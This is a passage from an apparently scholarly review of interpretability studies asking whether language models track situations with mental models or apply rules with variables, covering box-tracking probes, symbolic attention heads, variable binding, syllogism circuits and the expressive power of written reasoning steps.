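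The figure of 0.9 overstates how good that estimate is. Most of the objects are not in the box, so a probe gets many of them right by predicting that an object is absent. The probes identified 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they predicted to be in the box were actually there.

The final word is also an unlikely place for a complete record, because the model needs the contents of only one box at that point. Tang and colleagues therefore also probed the activations at the box number in each instruction. If the network keeps a running record, the activations at "1" in "Put the watch into Box 1" might show that the box now holds the apple and the watch. The probes performed poorly in both models. In CodeLlama, they detected only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were really there. In Llama 3.1, the figures were 51% and 15%.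 However, these probes read only the last layer, where activations mostly serve to predict the next token, so they could have missed a record in the middle layers.

Once it has the question, the network seems to collect the relevant facts about Box 1 in parallel, rather than go through the changes in order, one layer after another. If it went through them in order, earlier layers should show what the box held before the latest change. Tang and colleagues instead found that Box 1's earlier and final contents were easiest to decode at about the same layers, even when they included only questions that the models had answered correctly. Some small networks that researchers have trained specifically to track permutations work differently. Tang and colleagues suspect that the network collects the facts in parallel partly because every instruction names the objects it affects, so it can do without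 a running record.

The network handles an object added by "put" much as it handles one in the original description. It uses the same four steps as for the apple, and the order markers occupy the same part of the activations, although mostly different heads carry out the first two steps. The network can therefore look up the apple and the watch separately, but it isn't good at reporting both. After a single "put", the first object CodeLlama named was right 91% of the time, but its whole answer was right only 19% of the time, often because it listed only the original contents or only the new object.

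### A removal that ignores the box

Removal is harder to study because the correct answer leaves out the removed object. Tang and colleagues first measured how adding a removal sentence changed each object's probability as an answer. Removed objects became less likely relative to the others, even when they were removed from a different box than the one in the question.

They then trained probes to detect whether the activations marked an object as removed, and erased whatever the probes had detected. Erasing this removal tag at the object's name made the network include the object in its answer again. Erasing it at the box number had no effect, even though the probes had decoded the tag more accurately there, so a probe can read information that the network doesn't use.

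The tag that matters is thus attached to the coin in general, not specifically to the coin in Box 2. This causes no errors in the ordinary boxes task, because no object is in two boxes at once, so an object removed from its box is gone altogether. A network can therefore answer correctly without tracking which box the object was removed from, and its score would not reveal this.

Tang and colleagues identified three cases where this shortcut should fail and wrote 300 problems for each. One problem puts the hat in Box 3 and then says "Remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 contains the". The hat was never in Box 0, so it should still be in Box 3. A network that tags the hat as removed will leave it out. For problems where the network made this error, the researchers erased the tag at one layer to see whether the missing object came back. The table gives the result for the best layer.

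| Case | Left out, 13B | Left out, 70B | Repaired, 13B | Repaired, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0 when it is in Box 3; ask about Box 3 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Remove the pill from Box 0 when Box 3 also has a pill; ask about Box 3 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0; ask about Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

The first case has the highest failure rates, but the second is a better test. Nobody can remove a hat from a box it isn't in, so a person might reasonably assume that the writer meant Box 3. In the second case, the instruction makes sense and plainly leaves the other pill where it is. CodeLlama still omitted that pill more than half the time, and Llama 3.1 did so in about a quarter of cases.

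The third case shows that the tag alone can't explain the larger model's behavior. Llama 3.1 almost always correctly treated the peach as back, so something in the network must account for the order of the two instructions or outweigh the tag. Its repair rate of 50% means very little because there were so few failures. In CodeLlama, erasing the tag repaired only a quarter of these failures, probably because the network must also determine which instruction came last.

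### A running record or a model on demand

These experiments are good evidence against one kind of situation model, a complete record that the network updates after every sentence. However, they tested only models from 2023 and 2024, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and far stronger models now exist.

The prompts also contained no solved examples. Llama 3.1 gave fully correct answers to only 28.8% of these questions about boxes that had changed once, compared with 91.3% when the prompt included two solved examples. Part of that gap is due to empty boxes, which the models had difficulty reporting without examples. But the examples may also change how the models track objects. In CodeLlama, removing an object had more effect on boxes mentioned nearby than on distant ones when there were no examples, and this pattern nearly disappeared when there were. The method these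 models use when they track objects most successfully may therefore be one that nobody has examined yet.

A situation model also doesn't have to be complete or kept in one place. The fact about the apple can stay in one sentence and the fact about the watch in another, as long as the network can combine them when a task requires both. Human readers' models are incomplete too. Zwaan and Radvansky noted little evidence that readers track spatial layout unless asked to. If partial models count as situation models in people, they should count in language models too.

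But building a mental model on demand must differ somehow from searching a text. One difference is that a mental model should get the relations right, at least for the part of the situation it covers. The removal tag gets them wrong, because it makes a removal from Box 0 affect Box 3, whereas a partial mental model might just leave out Box 3. CodeLlama isn't applying a correct rule about removal either, because such a rule would have to mention the box. So at least for removal, CodeLlama's method fits neither account.

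A better test would use instructions that don't name the objects, as in the story where Anna empties the basket into the drawer. Suppose the coin is in Box 2 and the next instruction is "Empty Box 2 into Box 1". A single parallel search for objects mentioned with Box 1 would miss the coin.

### Why Paul didn't get through

The question of how little a situation model can contain already came up in one of the first intervention studies to look for such models. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) used Winograd-style sentences, in which changing a single word changes whom a pronoun refers to. In "Paul tried to call George, but he wasn't successful", "he" is Paul. If the last word is "available", "he" is George. No grammatical rule settles this, so a reader has to know something about phone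 calls.

One study examined ALBERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. ALBERT preferred the right person in both versions of a sentence for only 31.5% of the pairs, while people did so for 94.1%. The main analysis therefore included only pairs that ALBERT got right.

Yamakoshi and colleagues swapped activations between the two versions, one word and one layer at a time. In the early layers, only swapping the word that differed ("successful" or "available") reversed the model's choice. In later layers, swapping other parts of the sentence also had an effect, including "tried to call" and then the two names. As a control, they used sentences such as "They tried to call George, but … wasn't", where the verb form alone identifies the person. In these sentences, the information went mostly straight from the verb to the missing pronoun. Swapping "available" with the synonym "accessible"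 had no significant effect.

So ALBERT appears to combine "successful" with other parts of the sentence before it chooses a person. We would expect this if it builds a small model of the phone call. We would also expect it if ALBERT has learned that people who try things are the ones who succeed, which is closer to a rule, or merely that "tried" and "successful" often go together. Yamakoshi and colleagues worried about an even simpler shortcut, that ALBERT might choose a pie over a boat as the thing that "was tasty" regardless of the rest of the sentence. A further analysis suggested that such preferences didn't explain their results, but they left open whether ALBERT has a genuine situation model.

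They also pointed out that nobody could represent every property of everything in a scene. Any situation model has to be "lazy", adding only the relations the task requires, and choosing between Paul and George may need very few.

### Blue in reality, green in the painting

Texts also describe dreams, mistaken beliefs and what might have happened, which a reader has to keep apart from the facts. Similarly, a reasoner using mental models may need to hold several possibilities without mixing them up.

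Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied texts in which a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting, in someone's belief, in the past or in a hypothetical case. They conclude that the network stores the colours in the same format, which they call the value slot, whatever the context. A separate part of the activations, the router, determines which context's colour the model gives as its answer.

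To find the router, the researchers trained a small search to pick out a few directions in the activations that would switch the answer from one colour to the other when they copied those directions from another text. In Qwen2.5-3B, four directions were enough to switch every answer in new texts. A set of eight directions, trained on one kind of context, also switched 81% to 85% of answers for the other kinds, compared with 28% to 38% for random sets of the same size. Two other models with about 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

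The evidence for a shared value slot comes partly from a companion paper by the same researchers, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026). In that paper's experiments, directions trained to change what a character believes had 89% to 95% of their usual effect on questions about reality.

Because the search rewards switching the answer, it may find directions that can change the answer even if the network doesn't normally use them. Steele and colleagues therefore compare their results with random directions, but in the first test a single random direction switched 58% of the answers. Before the transfer tests, they set 0.7 as the minimum score for a shared mechanism, on a scale where 0 is the random result and 1 is complete transfer. All three models passed on average, at 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71, but two of them fell below 0.7 in some runs. The texts were also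 simple templates, mostly about four colours.

The choice of layer in Qwen raises another doubt. Steele and colleagues intervened at layer 34 of 36, but the heads that write the colour into the model's output do so mainly in layers 31 to 33. An intervention this late may change what the model is about to output without changing its representation of the cup. This is less likely in the other two models, where they intervened a little past the middle.

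Several language models did badly on one of the composite contexts tested. When a text said both what someone believes and what that person might believe, the models often gave the actual belief for both. This is a problem for the idea that language models reason with mental models, since that theory depends on keeping possibilities separate.

Another experiment tests more directly whether the colour belongs to a connected representation. The text included a sorting rule that sent blue and green things to Anna and red and brown things to Ben. If a situation model contained the cup's colour, changing that colour from blue to red should change both the reported colour and the person who gets the cup. But Qwen and Falcon3 can evidently report one colour and sort the cup by another. In Qwen, directions trained to change the reported colour changed it every time but never changed the recipient.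 Other directions always changed the recipient but changed the reported colour in only 32% of cases. The late layer used in Qwen could explain this result, but in Falcon3, where the intervention came earlier, the directions trained to change the reported colour still changed the recipient only 49% of the time.

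## Variables and rules inside language models

A rule with variables must apply equally to a coin, a pill and an invented word. To look for such rules inside networks, researchers use tasks that can be solved only from the arrangement of the words.

### Repeating the first word or the second

In one of the simplest tasks, a pattern of three words repeats either its first word (ABA) or its second (ABB). In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues tested seven-month-old infants with patterns of this kind, and others have since cited the results as evidence that people process symbols. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the task to Llama3-70B. Each problem has two complete examples and a third that lacks its last word:

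```
lamp   coin   lamp
rope   bell   rope
fork   shoe   ?
```

The answer is "fork". The researchers drew the words at random and never used the same word in two examples, so familiar associations couldn't help. The model was right 95% of the time.

They propose that three groups of attention heads solve the problem in turn:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" at the third word of each example find the earlier word that matches it. They pass on where that word stands in the example and little about which word it is. The final "lamp" thereby gets role A, because it matches the first word.
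2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" at the end of the text look back at the third words of the complete examples and predict that the next role is A again.
3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word with role A in the unfinished example and make "fork" the likely next word.

To show that the early heads pass on a role, Yang and colleagues needed texts in which the same word has two different roles:

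| | First text (ABA) | Second text (ABB) |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | lamp coin lamp | coin lamp lamp |
| Example 2 | rope bell rope | bell rope rope |
| Unfinished | fork shoe | shoe fork |
| Right answer | fork | fork |

"Lamp" and "rope" end the examples in both texts, but they have role A in the first and role B in the second. The researchers copied the activations at these words from the second text into the first. If the activations encode only the words, this should change nothing, but if they encode roles, the model should continue the first text as ABB and answer "shoe", which is wrong for both original texts. In early layers, the copied activations pushed the model towards "shoe". To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped the two words of the unfinished example, and the effect appeared in later layers.

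They also ablated the heads in each of the three groups, starting with those that had mattered most in the patching experiments, and the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they ablated the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of the network's heads to do as much damage. These tests used only 20 problems, but the difference was very large, and the model clearly needs these heads. It is less certain whether these heads could do the task alone, because nobody tested them with all the others disabled. Prakash and colleagues did run that test on their 72 heads.

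### How abstract the roles are

The roles are not perfectly abstract. The outputs of the first two groups of heads still carried some information about the particular words, which Yang and colleagues suggest might help explain content effects.

Another reason for caution is that the symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors (the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82). A function vector is a compact summary of a task, such as "give the opposite", that a model forms from examples. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested whether these summaries stay the same across formats, using seven relations, including opposites and synonyms, each presented in English, in another language and as multiple-choice questions. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly unrelated when one came from open questions and the other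 from multiple-choice questions.

Other heads represented the relation in much the same way in every format, but they had less influence on the answer. In each of the four models, the top 20 heads of each kind had at most four in common. In one test, the researchers wanted Llama 3.1 70B to give the opposite of "salty". Adding a function vector from multiple-choice questions mainly made an opening bracket more likely, because brackets belong to that format. A vector from the more abstract heads made "sweet" more likely whichever format it came from.

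Opiełka and colleagues didn't test ABA patterns, so format may matter less for those patterns. Still, a rule with variables should work the same way in a multiple-choice question as in a list, and the heads that control the answer don't seem to represent these relations independently of format.

### When networks learn to use roles

Nobody can rerun the training of Llama3-70B to find out why it developed these heads, so Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They used the same kind of problem, but with one complete example instead of two. The standard network was a transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2.

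Their main measurement comes from a role swap. They averaged the activations at the example's third token over many ABA problems, and again over ABB problems made from the same tokens, so that the two averages differed only because of the rule. In a new ABA problem, they then changed the activations at that token in every layer:

new activation = old activation − ABA average + ABB average

The flip rate is the share of problems in which the network then gives the answer that the other rule requires. A high flip rate means that the network encodes the role in much the same way regardless of the token, and that its answer depends on this encoding.

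Li and Webb varied the diversity of the training data in four ways:

| What they varied | Flip rate, least diverse | Flip rate, most diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training problems | Near 0% (200 problems) | 100% (100,000 or more) |
| Share of tokens with a fixed role | Near 0% (all tokens) | 98% (no tokens) |
| Number of different tokens | 0% (50 tokens) | Close to 100% (500 or more) |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) |

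These comparisons aren't equally informative. The networks that saw only 200 problems couldn't solve new ones, so it's unsurprising that they had no general code for roles. The ten rules were patterns of five tokens instead of three, so that comparison changed the length of the problems as well as the number of rules.

For the networks trained with fixed roles, half of the tokens appeared only in role A during training and the other half only in role B. These networks solved nearly all new problems of the same kind, but their flip rate was close to zero. For example, if "lamp" and "fork" always had role A in training and "coin" and "shoe" always had role B, the network can identify the rule as ABB when an example ends in "coin", without comparing "coin" with any other token. It can then copy the second token of the unfinished example.

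Li and Webb then reversed the roles. A problem might now read "coin lamp coin, shoe fork", which follows ABA, so the answer is "shoe". The shortcut gives "fork". Networks trained on 100 tokens with fixed roles failed this test, although their accuracy on familiar data had been nearly perfect. Anyone who tested them only on new problems with the usual roles would have concluded that they had learned the rule.

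With 10,000 tokens, however, the networks passed the reversed test even when every token had had a fixed role. Li and Webb take this as a sign that the networks had learned the rule itself. They may be right, but a network could also pass by using a different shortcut. It could learn that "coin" and "shoe" belong to one group and "lamp" and "fork" to another, and answer with whichever token comes from the same group as the last token of the example. For "coin lamp coin, shoe fork", this gives "shoe". Testing the network on tokens that belong to neither group would show whether it relies on this shortcut.

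A network's method can also change during training. The table gives flip rates from when the networks first solved the task, except perhaps in the fixed-role comparison. With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply long after accuracy had stopped improving. A far smaller network, with about half a million parameters, had a flip rate of 96% when it first solved the 50-token task, compared with 0% for the standard network at the same stage. Li and Webb suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

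The type of network mattered much less than the data. A multilayer perceptron, a simple network without attention, receives all five tokens at once and passes them through a few layers. It reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs with 10,000 tokens, although it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer. Three transformers that lacked features thought to help with symbols reached about 90% to 100%. The same held for a task that required linking people to their attributes, where the flip rate for binding markers fell from 100% to 44% when tokens had fixed roles. Li and Webb point out that the flip rate doesn't show how a perceptron carries out the task.

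Even their transformers applied the rule differently from Llama3-70B. They developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two groups of heads. The activations at the final position held both tokens of the unfinished example, each in its own subspace. Later layers rotated these subspaces for one rule but not the other, so the right token was always where the output layer could read it. To check this, Li and Webb trained probes on problems with one rule and tested them on problems with the other. In the first five layers, the probes followed a token's role, and from the eighth layer on they followed the right answer. Li and Webb didn't intervene on the rotation, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the roles.

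A rotation is enough when there are only two candidate answers. The network does not need to predict a role and then look up the word that fills it, which is the part of Llama3-70B's process that most resembles using a variable.

### Following a chain of assignments

Applying a rule once is easier than applying it repeatedly. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 38 million parameters on short programs such as this one:

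```
b = 8
d = 2
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of z, which is 8. The real programs had 16 assignments, many of them irrelevant, and finding the answer took one to four steps.

At first the network learned only that the answer is a number, and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56%, because the network had learned to give the number from the first line, or sometimes the second. Much later, accuracy rose above 99.9%.

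To find out how the trained network solves the problem, Wu and colleagues ran a copy of each program with a different starting number, such as b = 3, and copied activations from that run into the original run. This let them follow the number along the right-hand sides of the assignments, from "8" to the "b" in "q = b" and then to the "q" in "z = q". One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, so the network reuses at least some of its components. The network was just as accurate with pairs of letters and numbers it had never seen together.

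When the answer was on the first line, the network often still used its early shortcut of sending that number straight to the end. It did badly on such programs if they were much shorter or longer than usual. If the answer appeared further down, it could handle up to 13 steps. This is limited evidence for a general rule, because a program with 16 assignments and a 13-step chain has only three other lines, so there are few wrong numbers to choose from. In four-step programs, the patching experiments also failed to trace the number past the second step.

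Linear probes decoded the complete state of the program only 8.9% of the time, even at the best layer. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network tracks only the assignments it needs. But the network processes text from left to right and the question comes last, so it can't pick out those assignments in advance. If the value 8 has reached "z = q" before the question, the network must be doing similar work for other letters that the question might have named. It seems to work out consequences as it processes each line and store them at the relevant lines, where a probe for the whole state in one place won't detect them.

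The word "variable" can mislead here because it can refer to a letter in a program or to a variable in a rule. A letter in a program holds a particular value in that program, like a numbered box. The rule's variables appear in the step that the network repeats: if x equals y, and y equals n, then x equals n. Both a thorough rule user and someone who kept a table of the letters and their values would take that step at every line.

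### A circuit for syllogisms

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) applies these methods to logical arguments, which are closer to the dispute about reasoning. It examines how GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, completes a syllogism made of letters: "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct completion is C, but a model might wrongly answer B because "all A are B" has already appeared.

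The network starts with the mistake and then corrects it. Heads in early layers find the earlier "A are" and promote what followed it, which is B. Other heads detect that B has occurred twice. A head in the middle of the network then suppresses B, and later heads carry C to the end of the text. When the researchers disabled these heads, performance fell, and when they kept only these heads, it recovered completely. Replacing the letters with numbers, or "all … are" with "each … is", did not change this result.

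With meaningful words instead of letters, the model still needed the circuit. The circuit alone was nearly enough when the premises were true, such as "all men are humans", but not when they were false, such as "all people are blond". Kim, Valentino and Freitas also changed the subject of the conclusion, which should not affect the choice between the other two terms. The change had no effect on average with letters, but it considerably weakened the preference for the right answer with words. Other heads seem to bring in knowledge about the subject.

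GPT-2 Medium ranked C above B in only 67% of the letter syllogisms of this form, where guessing would give 50%, so the circuit explains a rather weak ability. Llama 3.2 1B, which got all of them right, showed a similar pattern of suppression.

Kim, Valentino and Freitas doubt that the circuit applies abstract rules as a human expert would. Their doubt seems justified, because suppressing a repeated term is also useful outside logic. In *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) compare syllogisms with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to". A known circuit completes this sentence by suppressing the repeated name, John, and choosing Mary. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas argue that models trained only to continue text can reach valid conclusions as a by-product of mechanisms like this one.

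The habit would also produce invalid conclusions. Consider "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are". C is again the only term that occurs once, so suppressing the repeated terms would give "all A are C", which doesn't follow. Someone who applied valid rules or looked for counterexamples wouldn't draw this conclusion.

Larger models show some division of labour among their attention heads. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Hong and colleagues on Mistral-7B and Gemma 2, in which some heads locate the relevant rule, some move information, some process it and some decide the answer. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), some models could still write steps in the right format after their "logical reasoning" heads were disabled, but could not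 choose the right rule. The Qwen3 models often lost the format as well. The "rules" in that experiment were statements in the prompt, such as "every tumpus is dull". A reasoner has to find the relevant statement whether it applies rules of inference to it or builds a mental model from it.

### Valid and believable

If a network judged arguments only by their form, it should represent whether an argument is valid separately from whether its conclusion is true. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested this in ten open models. For each model, they took the average activations when it called arguments valid and subtracted the average when it called them invalid, which gave a direction for validity. They got a direction for plausibility from a second set of questions, about whether single statements were true.

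In the two main models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the validity and plausibility directions had a similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The validity direction's similarity to directions for two unrelated judgements was no more than 0.13. Adding or subtracting the plausibility direction could reverse the models' judgements of validity, and doing the same with the validity direction could reverse their judgements of truth. Across models and prompts, greater similarity between the two directions was associated with stronger content effects.

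This is good evidence that the two judgements share something, but it may be only the last stage. The directions controlled the answers in late layers, where a network is about to output "valid" or "true", and those words have similar meanings. Two judgements could share a code for a favourable verdict even if the model reached them in different ways. The results for written reasoning fit this possibility. When the models wrote out their steps, the content effect in Qwen2.5-32B fell from 0.35 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 means that belief alone determines the verdict. The overlap, however, did not change significantly across models.

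Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to remove content from a language model's activations. They paired syllogisms about roses or dolphins with versions that used letters, and trained small added networks, called Abstractors, to predict the model's activations on the letter version from its activations on the original. While the model read a new syllogism about real things, they mixed the predicted activations into its middle layers.

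The score is accuracy multiplied by one minus the gap between problems where logic and belief agree and problems where they conflict. The average score for six models rose from 58 to 97 out of 100. The Abstractors learned only from English, but they also raised the score from 48 to 86 in six other widely used languages, including Chinese, and from 52 to 68 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

In English, all six models did better with the Abstractors than on the letter syllogisms themselves. Even a perfect translation from words such as "roses" to letters should do no better than letters. The training may explain this. It pulled each prediction towards a letter syllogism that had the same verdict and that the model had judged correctly, and pushed it away from one with the opposite verdict. The Abstractors could therefore have learned to recognise valid arguments and supplied part of the answer,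 so the results don't show that the models already had an abstract form of reasoning and only needed help to use it.

### A variable or a slot

In all these experiments, something in the network links an item to a role. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) suggest that this is how neural networks represent structure in general. If a network simply added up the numbers for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", it could not distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". So they try to reproduce a network's activations with a formula that pairs each item with a role:

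activation = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here f stands for an item, such as "cats", and r for its role, such as subject. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in f by every number in r, and W and b convert the result into the network's own format. When McCoy and colleagues replaced activations with the formula's output, the networks behaved almost as before. They found this structure in seven language models, and tested one of them on arithmetic, logic, code and sentences. The formula also worked for pairings absent from its training data, such as "scientist" as a subject. By changing one role, they could make a network treat "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

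This formula fits either account. The network has a variable if r₁ is "the x of Rule 1", and a slot in a situation model if r₁ is "the left end of the table". Many of the tests are also the same, because both a variable and a slot must accept any item and keep items distinct. To decide between them, we need to know what the role depends on and what else changes with it.

In the problem about the knife and the spoon, someone who uses rules substitutes the cup for z in one step and for y in the next, while someone who uses a layout keeps the cup at the right-hand end throughout.

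| | Variable in a rule | Slot in a situation model |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoner takes another step | The cup's role can change | The cup keeps its place |
| Someone asks a different question | The cup may get a different role | The same place serves again |
| An experimenter gives the cup another role | Changes the inferences that use that role | Changes the cup's relations to all the other objects |
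| The text allows two layouts | One set of premises is enough | The cup needs a place in each layout |

An experimenter could test the second row by asking different questions about the same table and comparing the activations at "cup". The question would have to come before the description, or it couldn't affect those activations.

The roles that Yang and colleagues describe look more like variables than slots. A word has role A only within its own example, and the role's value changes from one example to the next, from "lamp" to "rope" to "fork". This meets the three requirements for a variable, at least approximately. But the task gave slots little chance to appear, because the words describe no scene and there is only one question and one relation, that two words are the same.

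The binding markers for people and boxes are harder to classify. They stay with an item when the question changes, as a slot should, but they could equally well be addresses in a list of premises.

### Does completing a pattern count as deduction?

Two examples of ABA make it reasonable to expect a third, but the next line could follow any pattern. ABA problems therefore don't call for deduction, in which the premises guarantee the conclusion.

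The same machinery might still be able to perform a deduction. Modus ponens is also a pattern with roles, and rule theorists think that people apply it because of its form alone. A network that assigned P and Q correctly and filled in the conclusion would be doing the same, and it would be odd to demand more of the network than of the person. To carry out a longer proof, it would have to use each conclusion as a premise in the next step, and the network trained on programs did something similar with its assignments.

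To find out whether a network can deduce, researchers need to test whether it completes only valid patterns. "If P then Q; Q; therefore P" is invalid, but it is as regular as modus ponens, and a network could learn it from examples just as easily. Researchers could show a model two arguments of this form with the invalid conclusions filled in, then a third with new content, and ask whether the third conclusion must be true. If the model is only continuing the pattern of roles, it should accept the conclusion. If it can deduce, it should reject all three arguments. Rejecting them would still not show that the model uses rules, because a person could also reject them by imagining a case in which Q is true and P is false.

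## What written reasoning steps show

In a long deduction, each conclusion becomes a premise for the next step. A transformer that answers immediately can complete only a limited number of these steps, because it computes its answer in a fixed number of layers. If it writes out its reasoning first, it runs through all its layers again for every token and can use what it has already written. This is probably why language models needed more tokens to compare items that were further apart in a new order.

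Writing out steps also changes what needs explaining, because a network that keeps no running record of a situation in its activations can still keep one in its text, where researchers can read and alter it.

### Two records of the same swaps

Suppose a red, a blue and a green cup stand in a row and someone makes four swaps. One way to find the final order is to write down the row after every swap:

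```
                       left     middle    right
start                  red      blue      green
1. left and middle     blue     red       green
2. middle and right    blue     green     red
3. left and middle     green    blue      red
4. middle and right    green    red       blue
```

It is also possible to combine the swaps before looking at any cup. Whatever starts on the left goes to the middle in the first swap and to the right in the second. Working out the other places in the same way gives a rule for the pair:

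- Swaps 1 and 2: left → right, middle → left, right → middle

Swaps 3 and 4 repeat swaps 1 and 2, so applying this rule twice covers all four:

- Swaps 1 to 4: left → middle, middle → right, right → left

The red cup started on the left, so it ends in the middle, as the table also shows.

The table is a written situation model. The combined swaps are rules with variables, because "whatever starts on the left" can be any cup. A question about the third swap would distinguish the two, because the table shows that the green cup was then on the left, while the combined rules skip from the second swap to the fourth.

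Combining swaps has an advantage over updating the row one swap at a time when a network has few layers. The network can combine all neighbouring swaps into pairs at once, then the pairs into groups of four, and so on, so a hundred swaps take seven rounds instead of a hundred steps.

### How much one pass can do

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) study what a transformer could do with the best possible weights. Earlier proofs showed that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input gets. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, TC⁰ excludes some simple tasks, such as simulating arbitrary finite-state machines, which have a limited number of states and update their state with each symbol they read.

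A finite-state machine can track cups as they move, but three cups are too few to reach the limit of what a model with a fixed number of layers can do. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, explain that such a model can track three objects however often they move. The task becomes hard at five objects, where it is as difficult as simulating any finite-state machine.

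Three cups are easier partly because counting the swaps rules out three of the six possible orders without tracking any cup. After an even number of swaps, the colours run red, blue, green if you read from left to right and wrap around at the end, and after an odd number they run green, blue, red.

Merrill and Sabharwal show that the benefit of writing depends on how much the transformer writes:

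| Written tokens, for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n (10 for an input of 1,000) | At most slightly more |
| About n | Simulate any finite-state machine |
| Any fixed power of n, such as n² | Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and no others |

The results about what written steps add assume idealised attention and a small change to the standard design. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, so a large network may still solve many short problems in one pass. They show that some set of weights could do the task, but not that training would produce those weights. Experiments in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) still support the results, because written steps greatly improved accuracy at combining rearrangements, especially in networks with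 few layers.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes a typical proof, in which the transformer imitates a simple computer and uses its written tokens to track the computer's state and memory. Such a computer follows fixed rules and also records its current state, so the proofs support neither abstract rules nor mental models over the other as an account of reasoning.

Writing out reasoning steps may also help simply by making correct answers more reliable. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found that reasoning models were less affected by changes in wording on tests about what other people believe. They think this is because the models have become better at finding the right answer, rather than because they have learned a new way to reason about minds.

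### What networks learn to do in one pass

Belinda Li, Guo and Jacob Andreas studied how language models track a state without written reasoning steps. They trained small models, mainly a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the order of the objects after each rearrangement.

If the network updated the order by one rearrangement per layer, a probe at layer 5 should find the right order only up to about the fifth rearrangement. If it combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on, that limit should double with each layer. Probes and activation patching both suggested doubling, and Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step updating.

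Activations partway through these networks therefore seem to represent how a stretch of rearrangements changes any order the objects were in before it. This is more like the combined rule for the cups than like the table. But it may not be a general rule. A network could have memorised the results, since there are only 36 ways to combine two rearrangements of three objects, and 14,400 for five objects.

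Some of the networks also used the counting trick, in which early layers worked out whether the total number of swaps was even or odd and later layers worked out the rest. Two copies of the same network could learn different methods just because they saw the training examples in a different order. The method also affected their mistakes. On sequences longer than those in training, the networks that counted swaps could still tell whether the number of swaps was even or odd at lengths where they no longer got the order right.

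Li and colleagues studied small models trained on one artificial task, and they leave open whether language models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language. CodeLlama didn't update step by step either, since it gathered facts about a box only once the question named it. So neither study suggests that a network must simulate events one after another in a single pass. When a model writes out the row of cups after every swap, it may be using a different method from the one it would use to answer immediately.

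### One fact at a time

A language model that can keep a written record of a situation should be able to continue without the original text. Miller and Shridhar (2025), in *Beyond Pattern Recognition*, tested this with word problems in which people give things to each other. In a short problem, Ann might start with seven coins and Ben with four, and then Ann gives Ben two.

In one condition, the model read the whole problem and reasoned in writing. In the other, it received one sentence at a time, along with its latest record of who had what, and had to write an updated record. The table gives accuracy for the text-only models, with 400 problems for each number of transfers.

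| Model | Whole text, 1 transfer | Whole text, 6 transfers | Gradual, 1 transfer | Gradual, 6 transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94% | 64% | 48% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 91% | 75% | 27% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 99% | 90% | 62% |
| Llama 70B, trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 100% | 99% | 97% |

Miller and Shridhar conclude that language models are good at recognising patterns but struggle to build mental representations, which is a stronger conclusion than their results support. When the text was presented gradually, Llama 3.3's accuracy fell by an average of a little under a fifth for each extra transfer. We would expect this if the model made a mistake in about one update in five and couldn't correct it because the earlier sentences were gone. With the whole text in view, it could go back and check.

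The format of the records also affected accuracy. The models had to write them as JSON, a format for structured data, and Miller and Shridhar acknowledge that this might not capture how a model represents the problem. An 11-billion-parameter Llama that also accepts images got 22% of the one-transfer problems right with a text record, but 95% when the record came as a picture.

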